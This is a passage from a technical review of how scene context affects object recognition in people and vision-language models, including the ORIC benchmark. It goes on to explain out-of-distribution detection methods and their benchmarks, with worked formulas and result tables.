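Original surroundings raised people's accuracy by 28 points, and unfitting ones lowered it by 17. CRTNet showed much the same pattern. DenseNet could hardly use the scene, so it gained no accuracy from normal surroundings and lost only a little in unfitting ones. CRTNet was about as accurate as DenseNet in unfitting scenes and 33 points more accurate in ordinary photographs. Ignoring context to avoid these errors would therefore greatly reduce accuracy in ordinary photographs.

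The columns are less useful for deciding whether people or networks are better, because people could type any word after a brief glimpse, while the networks chose from a fixed list. People also lost 18 points when an object was pasted into a fitting scene, so pasting itself made the task harder for them. On the rendered images, CRTNet's accuracy across conditions correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.66 for DenseNet. But a version of CRTNet that used only its object-based prediction also reached 0.89, so the correlation is not good evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do.

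### ORIC

In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) studied this question in vision-language models. In one of their examples, GPT-5 recognised a computer mouse in an office but missed a prominent train there. In another, it reported a ball on a baseball field where there was none. They attribute both errors to conflict between the local visual evidence and what the scene suggests. They also argue that tests accepting only "yes" or "no" give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model trained on them learns to guess, and the scene is a good basis for guessing.

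A pilot study began with 50 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. The answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. Each photograph and its answer stayed the same, but the object in the question changed. For a photograph of a baseball field, "baseball bat" became "vehicle", which was present but less expected. For a field with a cow in it, "truck" became "sheep", which was absent but more plausible.

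Four models, including GPT-5, had macro F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases it finds), and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, random guessing scores about 50.

The pilot probably exaggerates the effect. With only fifty questions, a score near 60 has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the researchers chose the replacement objects by hand. The original questions also seem to have been unusually easy, since the same four models score only 87 to 89 in the researchers' larger test on POPE.

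ORIC-Bench is the full version, with 1,000 photographs from the COCO collection and 2,000 questions. The researchers automated the choice of objects:

- For "yes" questions, they ranked the labelled objects in a photograph by area and took the smaller half as candidates. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and asked whether each candidate would be present. They kept candidates for which it answered "no" and chose among them at random.
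- For "no" questions, they used CLIP to find the most similar other photograph. They then scored how well the name of each absent object matched that photograph, and kept the objects with the highest scores.

A manual check of 300 questions found six errors (2%). But only 169 of the questions were rated strongly incongruous and another 125 were rated borderline, so much of the benchmark may involve only mild surprises.

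The results below include two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro and OWLv2, which search an image for whatever objects the user names.

| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on ORIC-Bench | Present objects found | Absent objects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.03 | 79.55 | 74.55% | 84.68% |
| GPT-5 | 88.56 | 78.61 | 70.88% | 88.62% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.68 | 76.87 | 71.55% | 82.35% |
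| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 84.99 | 72.48 | 91.70% | 55.10% |
| OWLv2 | 86.53 | 72.02 | 63.10% | 81.40% |

The five systems lose between 8 and 15 points relative to POPE, a substantial drop but far smaller than the pilot's. Models with similar overall scores can make different errors. GPT-5 missed 29% of the objects that were present and falsely reported 11% of those that were absent. Grounding DINO missed only 8% but falsely reported 45%. For a robot that must avoid obstacles, GPT-5's errors could be more dangerous, and macro F1 would not show this.

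### Does context alone cause the drop?

Li and colleagues say that the pilot's failures were "induced purely by breaking object-context compatibility", because the photographs stayed the same, but the object in the question changed. A vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller, blurrier or more hidden than the bat, and "vehicle" is a broader word than "baseball bat". Asking about a sheep when a cow is in view tests whether a model can tell the two animals apart, as well as whether a rural scene makes it expect sheep.

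ORIC-Bench takes its object names from COCO's fixed list, which removes much of the naming problem. Size remains an issue because the method deliberately selects from the smaller half of the objects. But when the researchers compare small, medium and large objects separately, GPT-5 has lower recall on ORIC-Bench in every group.

| Object size | Share of POPE | Share of ORIC-Bench | GPT-5 recall on POPE | GPT-5 recall on ORIC-Bench |
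|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 27.6% | 44.8% | 78.24% | 67.85% |
| Medium | 34.9% | 41.2% | 88.48% | 71.69% |
| Large | 37.4% | 14.0% | 94.30% | 84.34% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much object size matters. Weighting each size group by its share gives GPT-5 an overall recall of about 88% on POPE and 72% on ORIC-Bench, a gap of 16 points. If POPE had ORIC-Bench's mix of sizes, GPT-5's recall there would be about 85%, so the different mix explains about 3 of the 16 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the same calculation gives about 3 of 14 points.

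Most of the gap remains, but context may not explain all of it. The three size groups are coarse, so the small objects in ORIC-Bench may still be smaller than those in POPE. A large object can also be hard to see, such as a dining table that fills much of a photograph but is mostly hidden under plates. Even ORIC-Bench's large objects come from the smaller half of the objects in their own photographs, so they are less likely to be the main subject.

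Questions about absent objects give cleaner evidence, because object size can't affect the results. GPT-5 rejected 96.12% of absent objects when the researchers chose them at random, but 84.45% when they used CLIP to choose plausible ones. Some of the plausible objects may have looked like something in the picture, as with the sheep and the cow, but plausibility is the most obvious difference between the two sets. For present objects, GPT-5's recall fell from 81.53% with random choices to 71.92% with selected ones, though size and visibility may again have contributed.

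Context probably causes a good part of the drop, but the claim that it causes all of it is too strong. A better test would show the same object at the same size and angle in expected and unexpected settings. The renderings by Bomatter and colleagues come close to this and show an effect of context, though they were tested on people and much older networks.

ORIC-Bench also tests exceptions by design. When the view was poor, even a recogniser that applied Bayes' rule perfectly, using accurate frequencies from ordinary photographs, would do worse on it than on those photographs. A low score therefore doesn't show by itself that a model gives context too much weight. The 10-point loss on large objects is more suggestive, because large objects usually provide strong local evidence.

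The researchers also tried to reduce the errors by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions built the same way from other COCO photographs. The model produced eight answers to each question, and the training made correct, properly formatted answers more likely. Its F1 on ORIC-Bench rose from 79.55 to 82.79. Most of the gain came from absent objects, where correct rejections rose from 84.68% to 89.83%. Recall of present objects rose only from 74.55% to 75.92%, so the model still missed about a quarter of them.

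The fine-tuned model also improved from 87.48 to 90.49 on 200 questions from AMBER, another benchmark for false reports, so its gains weren't limited to ORIC-Bench. But the researchers compared it only with the original model, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They didn't fine-tune another model on 600 ordinary questions for comparison, so it's unclear whether the unusual contexts caused the improvement.

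### How much a single object reveals about its scene

An object is also evidence of its setting, so a hydrant suggests a street. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA 1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B. They took 2,392 examples of objects in eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens and forests, and replaced everything except the object with grey. They then asked the models to choose the scene.

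LLaVA chose the correct scene 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many of the errors were reasonable, since the scores rose to about 85% when the researchers accepted any scene in which the object appears in their dataset. Objects that occur mainly in one kind of scene were the most informative. When the models failed to name the object, LLaVA still identified the scene 41.8% of the time and InternVL 31.0%.

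An unexpected object can therefore go unnoticed, but it can also mislead a model about the setting. The object is evidence for a different scene, and a model that gives it enough weight may misjudge where it is. Vilas and colleagues did not test such conflicts, because their objects all came from ordinary scenes, but their results show that models have the necessary associations between objects and scenes.

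They also tested object naming with and without the background. InternVL named 91% of objects correctly in the full scene and 76% in isolation, as one would expect if context helps. LLaVA was more accurate in isolation, at 71%, than in the full scene, at 62%. The researchers suggest that the background distracts LLaVA, but the task may also have been less clear in the full scene, where the prompt asked for the object in the image without indicating which one. The design may have inflated InternVL's gain from context, because the wrong options were objects typical of other scenes and a model that recognised the scene could eliminate many of them.

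In both models, the background changed the representation of the object itself. The researchers compared the embeddings of the object's region with and without the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, the average was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL. The models were more likely to name an object correctly when its embedding changed less, even after accounting for the object's size. This is a correlation, but it fits the example of the cat misidentified as a zebra. By the time a model answers a question about an object, its representation of that object already includes some of the surroundings.

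### Newer models

The version of GPT-5 in the ORIC tests dates from August 2025, so its score of 78.61 is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Recent papers can also test older models. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested people and eight models on generated pictures that violate common sense, such as a boat in a bathroom. People scored 96.04%. The best model, GPT-4.1, which is even older than GPT-5, scored 60.03%, compared with 86.08% on ordinary generated pictures.

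Part of GPT-4.1's drop comes from the questions. For the ordinary pictures, Lin and colleagues replaced the questions about the oddity with easier ones, and models could answer one of the replacement types correctly over 95% of the time without a useful image. Of the five kinds of violation, GPT-4.1 did best on objects in unlikely settings (62.30%) and worst on objects in impossible states or with the wrong function, such as burning ice (45.45%). Unlikely settings may therefore be among the easier violations for such models, at least when the odd object is large and central, as it had to be in these pictures.

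In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models and measured each model's expectations directly. They asked each model a multiple-choice question without the picture, then again with it. When the first answer conflicted with the picture, they recorded whether the model kept it. GPT-5.5 kept its first answer in 26.01% of conflicts, Gemini 3 Flash in 28.64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30.44%.

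GPT-5.5 got 30.06% of these conflict questions wrong. On 26.01% of the questions, it kept the answer it had expected before seeing the picture, so that answer made up about 87% of its errors. The share is about 89% for the other two models, and would be about 33% if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Expectation therefore seems to determine which mistakes these models make, although the questions cover arithmetic and customs as well as scenes. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help Qwen3-VL-8B, the only model Ma and colleagues tried it on. The model kept its original answer in 42.67% of conflicts normally and 47.71% when it reasoned first.

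The most recent results come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models, from the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 generations, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On groups that test vision, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 90.2% chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, while Claude Fable 5.2 had a 62.4% chance.

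Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, but most of these were not obviously due to expectations. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Models answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one they were given in only 8% of wrong answers, and these include altered riddles with no picture. Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to assign the causes, so the shares are approximate. They did not set out to test objects in unexpected scenes, so the 8% may be low partly because few of their questions showed something unlikely for its scene. The single-try scores make it likely that current models would beat GPT-5 on ORIC-Bench, but they don't measure how often those models still miss an object in an unexpected setting, such as a train in an office.

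## How do detectors decide that an image is out of distribution?

Most detectors score an image using numbers the model computes anyway, such as its class scores or its embedding of the image. More normal images usually get higher detector scores. Studies of these detectors usually report the version of FPR95 that counts anomalies accepted as normal.

### Class scores

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the raw scores f into probabilities that add up to 1:

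p(c|x) = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as the score. If an image fits no class, the probabilities should be spread out, so the largest should be low. But such an image can still get a high probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

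Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the same raw scores differently. Their energy score, with the sign turned so that higher means more normal, is the log-sum-exp of the raw scores:

−E(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k)

This is a smooth version of the largest raw score. The two methods are closely related, since the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest raw score minus the log-sum-exp. That subtraction removes any amount that all the raw scores have in common. Three invented images with three classes show the effect:

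| Raw class scores | Maximum softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 6.0 |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | 2.7 |
| 10, 9.5, 9 | 0.51 | 10.7 |

The third row is the second with 8 added to every score. Softmax rates the second and third images as equally strange and the first as normal, while energy rates the second as the strangest and the third as the most normal. Neither method is right in general, because the third image might show several known objects at once or something new that shares features with every class.

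De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, distinguish level, which is how strongly the image matches its best class in absolute terms, from sharpness, which is how far that match exceeds the average over all classes. The softmax score keeps sharpness and discards level, while the energy score mostly does the reverse.

On a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that switching from softmax scores to energy scores cut the share of anomalies accepted at one threshold from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six test sets. Average AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

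One argument for using energy is that it follows the probability density of the training images, because training lowers the energy of those images. This seems too strong, because adding the same number to all of an image's raw scores leaves the usual training loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not determine their overall level, which energy depends on. That may be one reason energy works so unevenly across networks. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests (*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026), energy's AUROC on ImageNet was 0.84 with ResNet-50, an older network, and 0.59 with the newer ConvNeXt-B.

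Several methods try to improve the energy score by editing the activations in the network's last hidden layer before computing the class scores. ReAct clips the largest activations. ASH sets small ones to zero and, in one version, multiplies the rest by a factor that depends on their share of the total. That version had an AUROC of 0.90 with ResNet-50 but 0.27 with ConvNeXt-B, where guessing would give 0.5. Guglielmo and Masana attribute the failure to negative activations, which make the factor meaningless. ResNet-50 never produces them in that layer. The right edit also depends on the anomalies. Clipping suits noisier anomalies, and removing small values suits anomalies whose activations have more extreme values, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

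### Distances between embeddings

A second family ignores the class scores and measures how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the average embedding μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. The score for an embedding z is

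s(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse matrix makes distance count for less in directions where the training images vary a lot. Suppose their standard deviation is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A point 4 units from the nearest class average then scores −1 if it lies along the first direction and −16 if it lies along the second. The original detector repeats this at several layers of the network and combines the results. It also shifts each image slightly towards its closest class before the final measurement.

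The formula assumes that each class forms an oval cloud of the same shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops that assumption. The detector scales every embedding to length 1, calculates the distance from the test image to each training image, and uses the kth smallest distance. With k = 50, the detector classifies an image as normal if at least 50 training images lie within the threshold distance. It needs the stored embeddings but no class labels.

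### Training on sample outliers

The methods so far work on a finished classifier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead train the classifier on a second collection of images that belong to none of its classes. The training loss has two parts:

L = (error on normal images) + α × (distance from equal probabilities on outliers)

With three classes, the second part pushes the probabilities for each outlier towards one third each, and α sets the weight of this part. This training is meant to carry over to kinds of anomaly that are not in the collection. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to energy by adding a penalty when a normal image's energy is above one margin or an outlier's energy is below another.

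The gains can be very large. On the same CIFAR-10 tests, the share of anomalies accepted fell to 8.5% with the softmax version and 3.3% with the energy version. Both used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. The collection is so broad that it probably contains many pictures resembling the test anomalies, which were textures, house numbers and scenes. These results therefore may not show how well either version detects anomalies unlike those in the collection.

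### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns to produce images like those in its training set, and many such models can also estimate how probable a given image is. A detector can use the logarithm of that estimate, log p(x), directly as its score. But Hendrycks and colleagues observed that leading generative models trained on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, could assign higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports the same failure and suggests that the models capture low-level pixel statistics rather than what the pictures show.

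Better models might not solve this, because p(x) alone does not determine how likely an image is to be anomalous. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind ORIC) point out that this probability depends on the ratio p(x|OOD) / p(x).

They illustrate this with normal data centred on 0 and anomalies centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although anomalies are common near 2 and very rare near −2. Its AUROC is 0.855. A model that wrongly places the normal data far to the left gives larger numbers higher anomaly scores, and its AUROC approaches 0.921, so it detects the anomalies better despite modelling the normal data worse.

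The level of detail a model learns also matters. If a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, a model that learns how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as about 100 times less probable than a typical cat. This difference doesn't help someone who wants to find images of other animals.

Li and colleagues also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a more modern image generator trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well at detecting pictures of plants but badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy copies despite never training on them. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* notes that other measures and training procedures can make generative models useful, so the evidence is mainly against using plain likelihood.

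### Comparing images with class names

CLIP needs no training on the user's own images, only a phrase for each class. The similarity s_c is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the image and phrase c, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp(s_c/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much small differences count. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) uses the largest probability as the score and calls the method Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). On a hard task with similar classes, MCM improved AUROC by 13.1 points over a common image-only baseline.

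MCM can compare an image only with the classes on its list. Suppose the list contains horse, dog and cat, and a photograph of a lighthouse has similarities to them of 0.19, 0.17 and 0.17. With τ = 0.01, "horse" gets 79%, only because the other two match even less well.

NegLabel therefore adds words from outside the list. As *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes, it picks words whose embeddings are unlike those of the class names, to stand in for the unknown classes. The score is then the share of the total that goes to the real classes. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, write it as

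S(x) = Σ_pos exp(s/τ) / [Σ_pos exp(s/τ) + Σ_neg exp(s/τ)]

If "tower" is among the negative words and has a similarity of 0.23 to the lighthouse, the share for the three animals drops to about 2%. An okapi is harder to detect because the most useful negative word might be "antelope", which is a poor candidate for a list of dissimilar words because it is close to "horse".

### Do these scores measure the right thing?

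Li and colleagues argue that the first two families have a flaw that adjusting their formulas cannot fix. Distance methods measure whether an image produces unusual embeddings, and softmax methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, but neither measures the chance that the image comes from a different distribution.

Their argument about distances starts with training, which rewards only features that help separate the known classes. They trained a small network to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to separate dogs from cats, and the embeddings of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

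Three classes is an extreme case, so they also tested four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the embeddings of both normal images and anomalies. They treat the oracle's performance as a ceiling, because a real detector has no examples of the anomalies. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the two kinds of image on the harder test sets, and they call the remaining error irreducible. This is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find a boundary that a linear one misses, but it is hard to see how a detector without examples would find it.

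Ordinary detectors also fell well short of the oracle, and much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the anomalies. When Li and colleagues used both kinds of image to pick out the most useful directions in the embeddings, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped detect one set of anomalies made others harder to detect, so choosing the right directions required knowing the anomalies in advance.

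Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 other settings, including scanned documents and text. Most of the measurements tracked how embeddings change when parts of a network are switched off. A classifier trained with labels could identify the anomalies from these measurements with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. In these cases the measurements contained the necessary information, but the detectors had no way to pick out the relevant part.

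Balachandran also shows that a poor score can come from a faulty test. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos because its training data included the memos that were supposed to be anomalies. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, AUROC rose to 0.911.

Softmax methods can fail because an in-distribution image may deserve an uncertain label, while an image of something new may get a very confident one. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues tested how well the usual scores separated only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the AUROC was only about 0.6. After training on cars and trucks, a small network labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. Across 14 larger models and three sets of anomalies, detectors using the maximum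 softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of anomalies as in distribution.

They then went through the usual remedies:

- **Larger models.** ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best detector remained below the oracle.
- **Outlier exposure.** It improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on known classes under covariate shift, because the training had taught the model to be unsure about a wide range of images.
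- **An extra "other" class.** They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It handled bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** These estimate how uncertain the model is about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, while the number of possible new classes does not.

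A more accurate classifier is not reliably better at detecting out-of-distribution images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 using 21 detection methods and found that detection improved with classification accuracy at first, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

### Errors of any origin

The scores may still be useful to someone who runs a food classifier and cares only whether a label is likely to be wrong, not whether the picture comes from a different distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel designed their baseline to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution images. On ordinary test images, the maximum softmax probability separated correct labels from mistakes with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Flagging a photograph with several objects in it may be reasonable when the aim is to catch mistakes, since the classifier could easily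 have named the wrong object.

This is a good answer to the complaint about ambiguous images, but it doesn't address the images of dogs that a network confidently labels as trucks. Those labels are clearly wrong, and the softmax score misses them. The reply therefore supports using softmax as a filter for doubtful labels that takes little compute, but it gives no reason to trust softmax when it doesn't flag an image.

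### What broad pretraining adds

The other reply is that the dog experiment used networks few people would now choose. A model pretrained on a vast range of pictures has features for dogs whether or not the user's task includes them. Li and colleagues agree that such pretraining reduces the problem, but say it doesn't remove it. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved sharply when pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection they come from, even though accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

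A large CLIP model detected substantially more of the anomalies in ImageNet-OOD than ResNet-50 did, but still missed more than a third of them. With ResNet-50, the maximum softmax probability accepted 77.4% of the images as in-distribution. In Adaloglou and colleagues' tests of the CLIP model, MCM accepted 47.4%, and their own method, which finds suitable class names by grouping unlabelled images, accepted 38.3%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size as well as in training data.

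Negative words are perhaps the more interesting development, because they address Li and colleagues' main complaint. NegLabel's score compares the known classes with an explicit alternative, much as the ratio p(x|OOD) / p(x) does. It has the same difficulty as the extra "other" class, since the alternative must resemble the anomalies that turn up. In Adaloglou and colleagues' tests, NegLabel accepted only 2.5% of plant pictures, compared with 16.2% for MCM, but it accepted 62.6% of ImageNet-OOD.

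De la Jara and colleagues found the same dependence when they changed the known classes. NegLabel accepted 13.1 percentage points fewer anomalies than MCM with ImageNet's classes, but 6.8 points more with CIFAR-100's and 38.4 points more with handwritten digits. Its negative words were nearly the same each time, overlapping 89.5% to 93.0% with the ImageNet list.

Their wider results are the best evidence against relying on pretraining alone. They tested seven detectors with CLIP on 17 sets of known classes, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. On satellite images and line drawings, MCM performed close to chance, because even the normal images didn't clearly match any of their class names. On 200 species of birds, MCM accepted 23% of anomalies, while a method that used only the highest similarity accepted 2%. Softmax discards the level of similarity, which was almost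 enough on its own to detect the anomalies there. De la Jara and colleagues propose scoring each image on level, sharpness and an existing detector, converting each score to a percentile among normal images, and using the lowest. This cut MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%.

A classifier trained for the task can also make up for CLIP's weaknesses. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) report in *COOkeD* that CLIP without further training was very poor at detecting new kinds of texture when the known classes were also textures. A small ResNet-18 trained on texture images did much better. They average the class probabilities from CLIP, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings and an ordinary trained classifier, and this combination was more reliable across their tests than any one of the three.

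Broad pretraining therefore weakens the argument that a model lacks the necessary features, at least for everyday photographs. It does much less to weaken the argument that choosing the right score requires some idea of the anomalies.

### A known object in the wrong place

Adaloglou and colleagues include background changes among the covariate shifts that an ideal OOD detector should tolerate. By that standard, a detector that accepts the runner on the highway is working correctly. Detectors' scores tend to reflect this tolerance. In Jaziri and colleagues' tests, flipped photographs of known classes scored closer to normal than images of butterflies or digits did.

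None of these studies tested runners on highways, but the formulas allow some predictions. A classifier with classes for runners, cars and horses might give a runner alone raw scores of 8, 0 and 0, and a runner among cars 8, 8 and 0. The maximum softmax probability falls from 0.999 to 0.50, so a softmax detector might flag the runner among cars. It would also flag a runner warming up beside a car park. The log-sum-exp rises from 8.0 to 8.7, so an energy detector would rate the runner among cars as more normal than the runner alone.

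Distance methods have a better chance, because embeddings include some of the surroundings, as Vilas and colleagues found. An image of a runner on a highway could land far from the training images, but so could an image of a snowplough in a rare snowfall. And if the training images include any runners on highways, a nearest-neighbour detector may accept a new one. At the rate in the earlier example, 100,000 training images would include 100 runners on highways, enough to supply 50 close neighbours if their embeddings lie together.

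Outlier exposure would help only if the outliers included familiar objects in places they don't belong, but the usual collections are chosen for unfamiliar content. Adding pictures of misplaced objects would also train the model to be unsure that a runner on a highway is a runner. Likelihood under a generative model covers the whole image, including the combination of object and setting, but a distant runner fills few pixels, so the texture of the road could easily affect the likelihood more.

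With CLIP, the outcome depends on which words the image is compared with. If "runner" is on the list and the runner is prominent, MCM will probably find a good match and accept the image. If "highway" is among the negative words, NegLabel may flag the image, but it may also flag ordinary traffic. A user could instead compare "a runner on a track" with "a runner on a highway". This accounts for the setting, but someone has to decide in advance which combinations are normal.

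## How are out-of-distribution detectors tested, and what do the scores show?

Researchers usually test a detector by treating images from another dataset as anomalies. They train a classifier on one dataset, then have the detector score a mix of images from the second dataset and images from the first that were not used in training. A good detector gives higher anomaly scores to the images from the second dataset. Researchers therefore don't have to find real anomalies, but the test works only if the second dataset contains nothing from the known classes. The detector must also separate the datasets by what the images show rather than by incidental differences in how they were made.

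### OpenOOD

For years each team chose its own pairs of datasets for testing detectors. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared the choices in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark specifies which datasets to use with each of four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

In the ImageNet version, the normal images are 45,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The near-OOD group has 49,000 photographs from the SSB-hard dataset and 5,879 from NINCO. The far-OOD group has plants from iNaturalist, close-ups of textures, and varied everyday photographs from OpenImage-O. OpenOOD averages AUROC over the datasets in each group, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard despite having about one-eighth as many images.

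These results are for detectors added to an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. The last row comes from Mondal and colleagues, whose method, PLF, applies a three-segment piecewise linear function to each activation in the last hidden layer.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (2016) | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy (2020) | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ReAct (2021) | 77.4% | 93.7% |
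| ASH (2022) | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| PLF (2026) | 78.2% | 96.2% |

Ten years of work on such detectors added 11 points on far-OOD images but only 2 on near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is partly because researchers designed and tested most methods on far-OOD data. Changing the classifier helped more with near-OOD images. When they combined ASH with a classifier trained on artificially altered photographs, near-OOD AUROC rose to 82.2%.

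It is also hard to say which detector is best. PLF averages 89.0% over all five collections, the highest figure in Mondal and colleagues' comparison. But Guglielmo and Masana report 90.4% on the same average for SCALE, a relative of ASH that enlarges activations without removing any. That score is for ResNet-50, the network most papers use, and SCALE falls to 68.6% on ViT-B/16, a newer type of network. Guglielmo and Masana's own method, RAS, sorts an image's activations by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank in normal images. RAS scores lower than SCALE on ResNet-50 (86.6%) but much higher on ViT-B/16 (81.5%).

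### What the ImageNet test sets contain

Several newer test sets also treat ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones. ImageNet-O has 2,000 photographs from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Its makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to a known class, so the set is hard for that network. ImageNet-OOD is a manually curated set of 31,807 images in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

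*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the common test sets and counted an image as in-distribution if any object from a known class was visible, even in the background. In the Places test set, whose 50 scene categories were supposed to be absent from ImageNet, 59.5% of the sampled images were in-distribution. Some whole categories overlapped, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images happened to include a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

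NINCO, short for No ImageNet Class Objects, was built by inspecting every image by hand. It has 64 classes, most of them species of plants and animals.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large and accurate classifier, and reports the best result for each test set. The last column below gives the share of anomalies a detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal images, so lower is better.

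| Test set | Images | Share with a known class | Anomalies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Places | 10,000 | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | removed by hand | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | about 31,800 | removed by hand | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | removed by hand | 65.0% |

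The Places results look better than they are because the benchmark counts it as a success when a detector rejects an image that contains a known class. A perfect detector would accept 95% of those images, or about 57% of the whole set. EVA02-L accepted only 25.3% of the set, so it must have wrongly rejected more than half of the images that contain a known class.

Contamination can also make a better model look worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges and was penalised for accepting the image. ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and its detector got credit for rejecting the image. When the researchers removed such images from their Places sample, the Mahalanobis detector improved more than the softmax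 baseline, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between them.

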